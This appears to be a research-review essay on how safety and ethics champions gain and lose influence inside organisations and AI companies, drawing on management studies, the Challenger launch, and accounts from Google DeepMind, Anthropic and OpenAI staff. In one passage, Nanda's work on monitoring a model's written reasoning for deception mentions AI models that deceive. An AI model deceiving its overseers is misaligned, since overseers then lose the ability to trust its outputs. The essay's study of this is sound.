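The interviewers asked each manager about the last time they had tried to convince their boss of something important. In 37 of the 42 cases (88%), the manager had succeeded. The true success rate is probably lower, because managers may remember their successes better or prefer to talk about them, and some who lost badly may have left. This survivorship bias is a particular problem for studying safety. Several of the issues concerned hazards, such as a fault in a braking system, and one manager asked a drug company to remeasure how well a treatment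 for childhood tumors worked. The researchers classed 19 issues as risks, and the only failure among them was a proposal for a new way to act a light comedy. An account from an engineer who reported a braking fault and failed to persuade their boss would be more informative, but the sample has none.

### Trying again

People who fail to get leaders to act on an issue can try again. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (Howard-Grenville, 2007) draws on six years of observations, documents and interviews from a high-tech manufacturer, where a group wanted the company to consider the environment when it designed new manufacturing processes. The group's moves changed considerably over the period. Howard-Grenville attributes this to the assets the group gradually accumulated and to the adjustments it made in light of earlier attempts.

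She calls the process "resourcing", because an asset helps only when someone uses it. Good measurements don't help a seller who doesn't know which engineers would care about them, but the seller may learn this from a few failed attempts. We can't tell from one group at one company how often persistence succeeds. An equally patient group with less receptive managers might have achieved little after six years.

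People who persist in raising an issue are often frustrated. Earlier researchers had mostly linked discontent with fear, which discourages people from raising issues. Lauche and Erez (2023), in *The Relational Dynamics of Issue-Selling*, followed middle managers in six manufacturing companies who were trying to start a strategic renewal, and found that discontent could also energize them. This was particularly likely if the middle managers and those above them tried to see each other's perspective.

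Lauche and Erez describe three patterns that sellers and recipients produced together when dealing with discontent: productive confrontation, avoiding escalation, and "collective moaning". A senior manager who listens sympathetically to complaints and then changes the subject contributes to the moaning as much as the person complaining. A champion who did well under one chief executive might therefore achieve much less under another, even with the same skills and written role.

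### Issues with a moral side

Many people who push for safety do so for reasons that have little to do with their company's performance. Alt and Craig (2016), in *Selling Issues with Solutions*, point out that selling tactics, and so the knowledge a seller must gather, may vary with the type of issue. Tactics that work for a hospital budget may therefore not work for a moral concern.

Pratima Bansal's *From Issues to Actions* (2003) traced environmental issues through two organizations. She found that somebody had to care enough about an issue to take it up, and that it helped if colleagues saw the issue as fitting the organization's values. Her findings suggest that when a company describes itself as careful, its safety staff can appeal to that description, even if it is partly marketing.

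Christopher Wickert and Frank de Bakker's *Pitching for Social Change* (2018) is especially relevant to formal safety roles because it is based on interviews with corporate social responsibility managers, who had an official job but little power over the departments whose practices they wanted to change. They needed support from colleagues in those departments as well as from top management, and they built influence gradually by learning what those colleagues needed and where they would resist. AI ethics staff have often been in a similar position.

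People who try to sell leaders on a moral issue often hide their moral reasons. Scott Sonenshein's research, which Vacquier and colleagues discuss, found that they disguise their personal motives to avoid being accused of pursuing an issue for their own benefit. Making a business case is an obvious way to do this, but it can backfire. Suppose a researcher gets $5 million for a safeguard by arguing that it will save the company $10 million in legal costs. If the lawyers later reduce their estimate to $2 million, the researcher's argument becomes a reason to drop the safeguard, even though the danger hasn't changed.

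Open advocacy can also provoke confrontation and resistance, as it did for the people described in *Advocating against the grain*, a thesis on efforts to make drinking alcohol less normal in workplaces. They adapted by avoiding confrontational language, moving in small steps, learning what colleagues thought, and slowly building a network of supporters. Small steps are harder to take with a release decision than with a drinking culture, though a company can start by giving a model to a few trusted customers.

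### Champions and posts

Innovation researchers used the word "champion" long before anyone applied it to AI safety. In *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963), Donald Schön argued that organizations resist radical ideas so strongly that "the new idea either finds a champion or dies". A champion, in his account, takes up the idea as a personal cause, risks position and reputation for it, and uses informal persuasion and pressure to get the organization to accept it.

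*Champions of Technological Innovation* (1990), by Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins, compared 25 champions, people who had informally emerged as promoters of an innovation whatever their job title, with 25 matched colleagues who had not. The champions took more risks and were more innovative. They also tried to influence others more often, used a wider variety of tactics, and reported more of the behavior that researchers associate with inspiring leaders.

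The comparison shows what champions are like, but not how much they matter. To learn that, researchers would have to compare innovations that had a champion with similar ones that didn't, including those that failed. Schön's claim is also easy to make true by definition, because once an innovation succeeds, researchers can usually find someone who pushed for it.

Still, both works define a champion by what the person does rather than by their position. A company can therefore have an officer who carries out every listed duty and a champion lower in the company who has no safety title.

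### Earning room to dissent

Champions can be tiresome, and most groups have limited patience for that. The social psychologist Edwin Hollander explained in 1958 why groups tolerate dissent from some members more than from others. In his account, people earn "idiosyncrasy credit" by proving competent and conforming to the group's expectations, and they use it up when they break a norm. Someone with plenty of credit can dissent and keep their status, while a newcomer who says the same thing may only annoy people.

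Hollander tested the idea in a 1960 experiment with groups of engineering students. Each group included a planted member who gave the right answer on most rounds of a shared task but sometimes broke the procedures the group had agreed on. The others followed him more as his record of good answers grew. Breaking the procedures early reduced his influence more than breaking them later, after he had proved useful.

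Standing, in this sense, is partly something a person builds up and then uses up, and safety work makes it hard to build. If an engineer proposes a new feature and it sells, everyone can see that the engineer was right. But if a researcher delays a release and nothing bad happens, colleagues can't tell whether the researcher prevented a disaster or wasted a month. They can all see the drawbacks of the delay, so even a correct objection can use up standing that the researcher never regains. Safety staff may have to build much of their standing in other ways, such as finding bugs that others can check or helping a team ship on time.

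Another danger is that someone who waits to object until they have enough credit can always find a reason to wait longer, and may come to think like everyone else in the meantime.

A minority with no special status can shift some opinions by sticking to its position. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and his colleagues, people in groups of six named the colors of blue slides, and two planted members of each group called every slide green. The other four also answered green about 8% of the time, whereas people in groups without planted members almost never did. When the planted members were inconsistent, they had hardly any effect. Even the consistent minority's effect was small, though, and the participants were strangers naming colors, so disagreeing didn't put anyone's promotion at risk.

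### Rank against advice in the health service

*Change Agents, Networks, and Institutions* (Battilana and Casciaro, 2012) compares formal rank and informal position more directly. The study followed 68 change projects in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) for a year. Each project was run by a clinical manager (a doctor, nurse or other health professional with management duties) who had joined a two-week training program that required starting a project in their own organization. Some projects were routine, such as a computerized booking system. Others shifted power, for instance by letting nurses instead of doctors decide when a patient could go home.

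During the program, the managers named up to five people in their organization who regularly came to them for advice, and up to five whose advice they regularly sought. Battilana and Casciaro subtracted the second number from the first to measure each manager's prominence. A manager who named four people in the first group and two in the second would score 2. A year after the projects began, the researchers measured on a five-point scale how far each organization had adopted the change, and checked the managers' accounts with two other people there.

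| Characteristic of the manager | Estimated difference in adoption, in points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of prominence | +0.30 | +0.16 to +0.44 |
| One step higher in rank | −0.14 | −0.32 to +0.04 |
| Doctor instead of nurse or allied health professional | +0.18 | −0.34 to +0.70 |

These estimates adjust for the manager's experience and for features of the organization and the project. They suggest that a large benefit from higher rank is unlikely. The estimate for doctors is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, though one might have expected doctors to have a clear advantage in a health service they dominated.

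The result deserves some caution because Battilana and Casciaro set out to study the shape of managers' networks and included rank and prominence only as control variables, to rule out other explanations. Everyone in the sample was a manager at middle level or above, so the data can't show how a junior nurse would have fared. Colleagues may also seek a manager's advice because she is good at her job, and that skill might have got her project adopted even if nobody had asked her for advice. Personal networks clearly mattered, and the two researchers called them critical to success in Harvard Business Review (2013), but even their full statistical model explains only 29% of the variation in adoption.

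In a closed network, most of a manager's contacts know one another, while in an open network the manager is often the only link between groups. The study's main result is that which kind works better depends on the project. Battilana and Casciaro's estimates imply that a manager with an unusually closed network got about 0.3 points more adoption for a conventional project, and about 0.2 points less for one that departed strongly from established practice.

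One nurse with an open network wanted nurses to take over discharge decisions. She first told the hospital's management that the change would cut waiting times, which was a government target, then told the nurses it would give them more of a voice, and finally told the doctors it would reduce their workload. Another nurse tried the same reform at a different hospital. She knew the nurses well but not the doctors, and one doctor told the chief executive that he would not do it. A closed network worked better for a new booking system. A receptionist went along with it because everyone knew and trusted the person who proposed it.

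A request for one more test of a familiar kind is like the booking system, and a tight-knit safety team may be well placed to get it. A proposal to let safety staff hold up a release that product managers used to control is more like the nurses taking over discharge, and its advocate needs friends in departments that rarely talk to each other. But an advocate who tells each department something different loses credibility with all of them if they compare what they heard and find contradictions.

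A champion's success also depends on whom they are close to. In *Overcoming Resistance to Organizational Change* (2013), a further analysis of the same 68 projects, Battilana and Casciaro found that close ties to influential people who were undecided about a change made adoption more likely. Close ties to opponents helped only if the change was modest. They could hurt the chances of a more radical change, perhaps because the opponents could also influence the champion.

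The people who propose radical changes aren't always the best placed to get them adopted. *The Enabling Role of Social Position* (Battilana, 2011) studied 93 NHS projects and found that people's positions in the health service and in their own organization affected which kinds of radical change they started. In the later study of 68 projects, managers from primary care organizations, which had lower status than hospitals, proposed distinctly more radical changes but were no more successful at getting them adopted.

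Battilana and Casciaro warn that the NHS may be a special case. It is large and hierarchical, which may make informal channels unusually important for getting around resistance, and its norms are long established. In an AI company with fewer layers of management and newer norms, the people whom others consult might have less of an advantage. They might also have more of one if nobody is sure what the formal rules are.

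### Asking a company to stop

Most of the people in these studies wanted their organization to start doing something. A safety champion sometimes wants the company to hold back a product that is ready to sell, and the research has few examples of that. The braking fault and the childhood cancer drug come closest, but we know only that management took the issue seriously, not how much revenue it gave up.

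A halt is probably harder to sell. The nurse could offer the doctors a lighter workload, but it is hard to think of what a champion could offer a product team whose launch has just slipped by two months. The team can also put a figure on its losses, while the champion usually has only a disputed probability of harm. And people can see that a new booking system works once they use it, but a successful halt prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed.

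The best-known attempt of this kind failed. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the US space shuttle, recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly in the cold, and advised waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C). NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's senior managers conferred among themselves and withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle launched the next day and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

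The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced the engineers' failure partly to a rule of argument they shared with NASA, that engineers should support a recommendation with numbers. The engineers had seen the worst seal damage after the coldest earlier launch, but they had also seen damage after a warm one, so their charts didn't show a clear link with temperature. They had access to the right people and raised the issue before the launch. But they didn't have the quantitative evidence that both sides expected, so their worry about the cold, which turned out to be correct, looked to others like a hunch.

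A single disaster can't show how often such warnings fail. The *Challenger* engineers became famous because the shuttle was lost. If they had won the argument, NASA would have launched on a warmer day, probably without incident, and there would have been nothing to investigate.

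## How do safety and ethics staff gain influence inside AI companies?

The *Challenger* engineers had a recognized place in the launch decision because NASA wanted Thiokol's recommendation before it flew, but AI ethics staff at technology companies have often had no such role. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on the lead researcher's interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers whose job was to get product teams to check AI systems for unfair or harmful behavior. These workers could recommend changes but usually couldn't require a team to make them before a launch.

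Product teams were mostly friendly and told the ethics workers they were happy to help. Support from senior leaders was harder to get. One former engineer, whom the study calls Morgan, said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. The workers therefore relied on personal relationships, allies in middle management and diplomacy. Before presenting his results to a team, one of them, Dave, found out whose opinion carried the most weight there, and asked the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team to help him get the right people to attend. Ayesha had to message engineers often enough to make progress but not so often that she annoyed them. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams build a better product.

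These methods worked with only some teams. Ethics workers tended to spend their time with teams that cared, and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so the most careless teams may have received the least scrutiny. A director at a large company told the interviewer that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

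### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

Ali and colleagues describe three main obstacles. The first was the launch schedule. Product managers controlled the time and money for each product, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Consultations at the design stage went better.

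Metrics were the second obstacle. Companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, which rarely reflect harm. An intern called James had to look for evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. Engineers who agreed to test for fairness often asked for a pass mark, perhaps 80% or 85%, but the ethics workers had no agreed number to give them.

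The third obstacle was frequent reorganization. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. Ali and colleagues conclude that reorganizations also broke up relationships that ethics workers had spent time building. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the case they describe in detail is about lost knowledge, but the effect is plausible. If a manager who made room for safety tests moves to another product, a champion who relied on that manager can lose influence while staying in the same job.

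### Decoupling

Ali and colleagues attribute these experiences to decoupling, the gaps between an organization's policies, practices and results. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who developed the idea in 1977, argued that organizations adopt formal policies partly to satisfy outsiders, then shield everyday work from those policies. For example, a school principal can announce a new teaching method but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers use it.

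In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell suggested that staff are more likely to follow a policy without achieving its purpose when results are hard to measure. For example, a team might complete every fairness review and still release products that are no fairer. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is a likely example, but much of what their interviewees described, such as teams that ignored advice or never asked for it, looks more like a gap between policy and practice. They also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that were not carried out.

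Decoupling makes individuals more important, because when a policy doesn't settle what a team does, the outcome depends on whether somebody persuades the team. Ali and colleagues therefore call their interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs". A few interviewees worked at companies that had begun to require an impact assessment early in development and to send sensitive products to a committee for approval. They mostly welcomed these requirements, because a team then had to deal with a reviewer whether or not it wanted to.

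Persuasion is also risky for the person doing it. Sam, another interviewee, said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous company and left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, without the seniority to make that decision or any protection if people resented it. Interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalized backgrounds, who were also often the most committed to the work. The researchers contacted more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited nondisclosure agreements or legal advice, so some of the worst conflicts may be missing from the study.

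### Seniority, volunteers and outside pressure

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Several said their seniority was why colleagues listened to their concerns. Their ability to resolve a dispute often depended on their network of trusting relationships. On average, the interviewees had been with their employers for almost five and a half years, long enough to build up the kind of credit that Hollander described.

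Eleven of the 26 did this work on top of their official jobs, and some volunteers risked their own promotion. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model due for release, and the company set up a full-time team only after seeing their findings. One person circulated screenshots of troubling results among important colleagues. Others warned of bad publicity by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out.

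Practitioners may want formal powers so that they don't have to depend on persuasion. Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups recommended creating a power to veto AI systems and not letting anyone override a veto for other reasons. They wanted this power to be available at many levels, including to oversight committees and board members.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) warn in *Owning Ethics* that ethics staff can adapt too well to their company's culture. They interviewed 17 people, mostly "ethics owners", whose companies had made them responsible for ethics across several departments. Their colleagues tended to believe that talented engineers can handle any problem, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market will reward the best products. An ethics owner who presents a problem as a technical flaw with a technical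 fix will get a better hearing, but may stop asking whether the company should build the product at all. One senior leader said in an interview that an ethics process must not be a "massive roadblock that adds no value", because people would skip it.

Companies seem to know that these jobs depend on personal influence. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023) draws on 79 job postings and interviews with 14 people in such roles. It lists relationship building as a skill for directors and stakeholder engagement as a skill for managers. A new director hired for these skills still has to build the relationships after starting the job.

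The interviews in these studies took place between about 2019 and 2022, before frontier developers had adopted safety frameworks. Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with at least about 6,000 employees, and Metcalf and colleagues' at companies with more than 1,000, so neither group included staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, which were smaller at the time. Most of the interviewees dealt with unfairness and similar harms in existing products. Someone who worries about a future catastrophe has even less to measure, though at a frontier developer that person can now point to a published threshold.

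### Getting a method into Gemini

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In September 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization with a podcast, how safety staff get their methods into Gemini, the company's main model. He wanted good tools, such as ways to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, ready before anyone urgently needed them. When a problem turns up late, engineers usually train the model on more examples of the behavior they want. Nanda thinks this often works, but not for deception.

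His team has a lot of freedom to choose what it studies, but it is much harder to get a method into a finished product. Nanda said that the people who decide care about four things:

- whether the method solves a problem that matters to them;
- whether it makes the model worse in other ways;
- how much it costs to run;
- how much work it takes to install.

Researchers often overlook how many harmless requests a safety method could block. Even a monitor that wrongly blocks only one harmless request in 1,000 would block a million out of every billion. Changes to shared code can also cause resistance, even if the method costs little to run, because each team that uses the code has to check that the change won't break its own work. Nanda therefore advises safety researchers to find colleagues who want the method for other reasons, and to write the code themselves before asking anyone to adopt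 it.

For larger decisions, Nanda recommended becoming a neutral technical adviser trusted by decision-makers. Such an adviser has to say when a danger is exaggerated as well as when it is real, or people will stop listening. Nanda credited his manager, Rohin Shah, with moving Google DeepMind in safer directions largely in this way. He thinks advisers can do this because large companies are "not efficient markets internally". Busy people can leave a useful safety measure that nobody objects to undone for a long time.

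Formal rules can help an adviser too. Nanda said there was suddenly a lot of energy for developing safeguards when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for cyberattack ability under the company's safety framework. He called such moments "managed crises", because a test result creates the urgency that would otherwise come from an accident. An adviser who has a method ready can then get it adopted much faster.

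Shah heads the company's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He gave a similar account to the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, in December 2025. He said Gemini has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a safety change can interfere with any of them, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Shah said the company does care, but he advised people who want changes to treat it as "apathetic", show exactly what it needs to do, and explain why the change won't make anything else worse.

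Shah's account supports Nanda's description of the obstacles, but the two work together, so it isn't independent evidence of their influence. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organization METR, is more doubtful. As Wiblin summarized her view to Nanda, many technical people join AI companies hoping to influence big decisions, but this takes a talent for building consensus, and they spend most of their time on research. Nanda partly agreed, saying that most safety staff at Google DeepMind help by supplying evidence and working code to a few senior colleagues who deal with the rest of the company. A champion's standing may therefore depend partly on work by people whom the decision-makers never meet.

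### Standing used to loosen a rule

Holden Karnofsky used his influence at Anthropic to make a safety policy less strict. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, credit him with leading development of the version that dropped the company's commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. He had helped METR develop the basic idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 as an adviser reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That post gave him no authority to approve changes to the policy, because the board made that decision. He also had unusually good access because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is the chief executive's brother-in-law.

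By his own account, Karnofsky pushed for the change for about a year. He thought the old policy could commit Anthropic to a pause of possibly several years while its competitors carried on, and that this would not make the world safer. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive precautions. Anthropic gave similar reasons when it announced the new version, arguing that the evidence on whether models had crossed thresholds was too ambiguous, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that a single company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

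Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Karnofsky. Outside the company, Williams and Freund confirm his role, as does the blogger thezvi, a critic of the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi adds that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky led the change, but he may not have had to persuade reluctant leaders to accept it. Anthropic's leaders had their own reasons to want a less demanding policy and might have adopted one without him. His record of arguing for safety may have mattered more in making the change respectable, since colleagues could hardly dismiss it as the work of someone who didn't care about the risks.

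People disagree about whether the result was less cautious overall. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, the company promised to publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favorably, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Karnofsky believes the new policy will reduce risk more effectively, so he saw himself as still acting as a safety champion, but someone who valued the old commitment would think he used his credibility as a champion to weaken it.

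The old policy had also helped safety staff get things done. Anthropic reports that it developed better filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with the policy. According to Karnofsky, this took cooperation from many parts of the company with different priorities, which the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated through regular meetings with people in many departments. The written rule gave the officer a reason to ask busy colleagues for help. An adviser who persuades a company to relax a rule may therefore make it harder for other safety staff to get help later.

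### An adviser to the board

Miles Brundage held a largely advisory post at OpenAI. He described it in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* as advising the company's executives and board on AGI readiness, which means how well prepared the company and the world are for AGI. *Miles Brundage*, a short Lawfare biography, gives his former title as senior advisor for AGI readiness.

Brundage credited the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. He also credited them with driving the company's first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results. The practices are easy to confirm, since OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described tests by more than 50 outside experts. It is much harder to establish whether Brundage's teams persuaded the company to adopt these practices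 or whether its leaders already wanted them. Both practices give a company more information about a model but leave it free to release the model anyway.

Brundage had less success with his broader aim. When he left, he thought that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes him as writing that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He also described the remaining gaps as substantial, even though he had access to the people in charge and believed that they agreed with him about the problem. Such agreement is easy to give because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular delay or expense.

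### Researchers who are hard to replace

Researchers can also change a company's course without persuading anyone, if it fears losing them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, for the news site Axios, that competition for the most sought-after researchers had driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

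As an invented example, suppose refusing a request would make each of ten leading researchers 5 percentage points more likely to leave, and each departure would cost the company $100 million in lost work and recruitment. Refusing would then cost 10 × 0.05 × $100 million = $50 million on average. The company would do better to grant any request that costs less than that, even if its leaders thought the researchers were wrong about the danger. This leverage differs from trust because it depends on how much the company needs the person, and companies may need the people who improve models' capabilities more than they need safety specialists. A safety team with little bargaining power of its own could gain some by winning over those colleagues.

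Curi reported several changes at OpenAI that researchers had wanted. The company's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed there was a lot of internal debate, but said the company's policy positions ultimately followed from what it was seeing in its own technology.

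Researchers' effect on Anthropic is less clear. Curi reported that they had complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials, but she did not report a specific concession from the company. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed open letters together, including a petition on "pacing the frontier" that more than 1,000 of them backed. Signing with that many colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, as Sam and Dave did, because a company can't easily punish 1,000 people.

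Having scarce skills doesn't protect every employee from being fired. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi presented this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent, although OpenAI said the reason was a breach of trust over information.

### When caution is cheap

Most of these successes have an explanation that gives insiders much less credit. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to a growing political backlash and more scrutiny of safety incidents. Once they expected some regulation anyway, they had good reason to support bills they could influence. Brockman saved money by not donating, and none of the changes Curi reported at OpenAI required it to hold back a model. Methods that are cheap and easy to install also do better on Nanda's four questions, and Karnofsky was asking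 Anthropic to relax a demanding commitment.

Safety measures that require little sacrifice can still prevent harm, but a company may not take them unless someone inside does the work. Nanda argued that a company left to commercial incentives would eventually address many safety problems, but late, hastily and with less effective methods. If he is right, his team makes a difference even though it rarely asks the company to give up much. Outsiders can't easily check this, because it depends on what the company would have done without the team.

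Even insiders can't easily tell how much an adviser influenced a decision. An adviser remembers the meeting in which the chief executive agreed, but may not know that a lawyer or a large customer had made the same point the day before. Advisers can also get too little credit. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so some of the most expensive decisions that safety staff influenced may never become public.

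Requests that would require a company to give up a lot are better evidence of staff influence than requests it can easily grant. Ali and colleagues' interviewees often met resistance when their advice would have delayed a launch, which fits the view that companies listen mainly when caution requires little sacrifice. But the interviewees generally lacked the authority to insist and had little support from senior leaders, so their experience doesn't show how much a better-connected adviser could persuade a company to give up.

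## What is lost when a champion leaves?

If a champion resigned, comparing what the company did before and after is a misleading way to judge how much the champion mattered. People often resign after losing an argument or a powerful ally, so the company may have changed course while the champion was still there.

Suppose a champion asks for a delay or an extra test ten times a year. In the first year, the company agrees eight times. Early in the second year, the chief executive decides to launch models faster. The company agrees only three times that year, and the champion resigns in December. In the third year, a successor makes ten similar requests and the company agrees to two. Annual refusals rose by six between the first year and the third, but five of those six were added before the champion left, so comparing only those two years would overstate the effect of the departure.

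There was one more refusal in the third year than in the second, but that difference may understate the effect of the resignation. If the chief executive saw the resignation coming, she already had less reason to defer to the champion in the second year, and some of that year's refusals were an early effect of the resignation. The true effect could be anywhere from one to six extra refusals, and the company's record isn't enough to narrow the range.

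### Deaths and dismissals as evidence

Economists avoid this problem by studying people who left for reasons unrelated to their work. They often use sudden deaths, such as those from heart attacks, because these aren't caused by how a colleague's project is going. They also need a comparison group, because people's output changes with age and circumstances. If researchers who lost a colleague go from four papers a year to three, while similar researchers go from four to three and a half, the death accounts for only half a paper a year.

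Forced exits can serve the same purpose. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) cites research by the economist Fabian Waldinger on the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists. Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The government chose its victims by descent, so the dismissals had nothing to do with how well a collaboration was going. A company's firing of a safety researcher after a dispute provides much weaker evidence, because the dispute may already have damaged the researcher's standing.

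Studies of deaths could overstate what a company loses when a champion resigns, because someone who resigns can introduce a successor to the right people and answer questions for months afterwards. They could also understate the loss, since colleagues may take a resignation as a judgment on the company. The studies come from fields far from AI safety, so their percentages don't carry over directly, but they are still useful for separating losses that a company would suffer at the same time.

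### Access to a decision-maker

Many lobbyists in Washington used to work for members of Congress. Critics accuse them of selling their connections, while the lobbyists tend to say that clients pay for their expertise. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by tracking lobbyists' revenue when the senator they had once worked for left office. Revenue fell by 24% immediately and stayed lower for a long time. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about policy and lawmaking, so the drop reflects the lost connection.

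In a 2010 summary of an earlier version of their paper, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice, lasting at least three years. They considered whether weaker staff might have worked for senators whose careers were already declining. Revenue should then have fallen gradually, but it dropped abruptly when the senator left. It also dropped for lobbyists connected to a small group of senators who left unexpectedly, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

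In this study, the senator leaves and the lobbyist stays. The closest parallel in an AI company is a champion whose main supporter on the leadership team moves on. The champion keeps the same post and expertise but loses the person who used to listen. When the champion leaves instead, the chief executive stays, but the champion's successor has no history with her. A successor with equal expertise is then in much the same position as a lobbyist whose senator has just left.

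The loss depends on how powerful the contact was. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost more revenue when that senator left office if the senator had been more senior. For former House staff, the earlier draft of *Revolving Door Lobbyists* found an effect only if the member had been senior or had sat on an important committee. By the same logic, a champion's departure may do little to weaken the influence of safety concerns on an AI company's releases if the champion's friends had no say in them.

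Revenue is an imperfect measure of influence because clients can overestimate what a connection achieves and pay accordingly. The 24% figure may also understate a safety adviser's loss of influence. A lobbyist can have several useful contacts and lose only one, while a safety adviser may depend almost entirely on the chief executive.

### Ideas and teamwork

Losing access has an immediate effect, but a company may not notice for years that it has lost a source of ideas. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at 57 on average. Each had about 47 coauthors on the staff of US medical schools. The researchers compared these coauthors' publications with those of similar coauthors of leading scientists who hadn't died, giving more weight to papers in widely cited journals.

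The coauthors' output fell by 5% to 8% and showed no sign of recovery. The fall became statistically clear only three to four years after the death. The researchers suggest that coauthors could work on the dead scientist's last ideas for a while, and that many had grants with several years left.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas. Those whose research most resembled the dead scientist's lost about 12% of their output, and coauthors of heavily cited scientists lost more than others. The researchers also tested several versions of the explanation that coauthors suffered because they had lost a powerful friend, as the lobbyists did, and found little support for it. Coauthors lost no more if the dead scientist had recently sat on a panel that reviewed government grants, or had worked with people who had. The researchers couldn't rule out some kinds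 of favor, such as influence with journal editors.

A similar delay is likely in AI safety. After a researcher leaves, the company can keep using the tests they designed, which may work well on the next model or two. The loss would become apparent when a new model can do something the tests weren't designed to detect.

The scientists in this study were exceptional. Jaravel and colleagues studied more ordinary inventors, using American patent and tax records from 1996 to 2012. They identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and 14,150 people who had shared a patent with them. Eight years after the death, these co-inventors were earning 4% less, or about $7,000 a year, than would be expected from the comparison group. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was down 15%.

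Most of the decline in patents came from inventions that the two people could no longer make together. The decline was larger when they had collaborated a lot. The pattern across collaborations suggested that people gradually learn to work well together, and didn't fit the idea that some pairs are a good match from the start. A successor can therefore rebuild this kind of knowledge, but probably only by completing several projects with the same colleagues.

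Inventors who had worked for the same employer but had never shared a patent with the person who died did no worse afterwards, and even produced slightly more patents, perhaps because they had a better chance of promotion or more access to the company's resources. The damage was therefore concentrated in a small group. If a champion had five close collaborators and each eventually became 15% less productive, the company would lose three-quarters of one person's work on top of the champion's own, while hundreds of other employees might notice nothing.

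The two studies differ on how far the losses spread. Close collaborators of the leading scientists lost only slightly more than casual ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. For the inventors, the losses were concentrated in close teams. A famous scientist's ideas can help people across a field, while a typical inventor mainly helps close teammates. A safety champion could resemble either. If engineers in many departments use the champion's methods for finding flaws, the loss could spread well beyond the safety team.

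Jaravel and colleagues also explain why a sudden loss can look gradual. Suppose an inventor's chance of a successful invention falls overnight from 20% a year to 17%. A group of 100 such inventors would produce 3 fewer inventions after one year and a total of 24 fewer after eight, even though their chance of success fell only once.

The loss is even harder to see with one company and a few models. Suppose a champion has a 20% chance of catching a serious flaw in any given release and a successor has a 10% chance. Over four releases, the champion would have a 41% chance of catching nothing (0.8⁴) and the successor a 66% chance (0.9⁴). Four releases without a catch are quite likely under either, so leaders could easily conclude that the successor is just as good.

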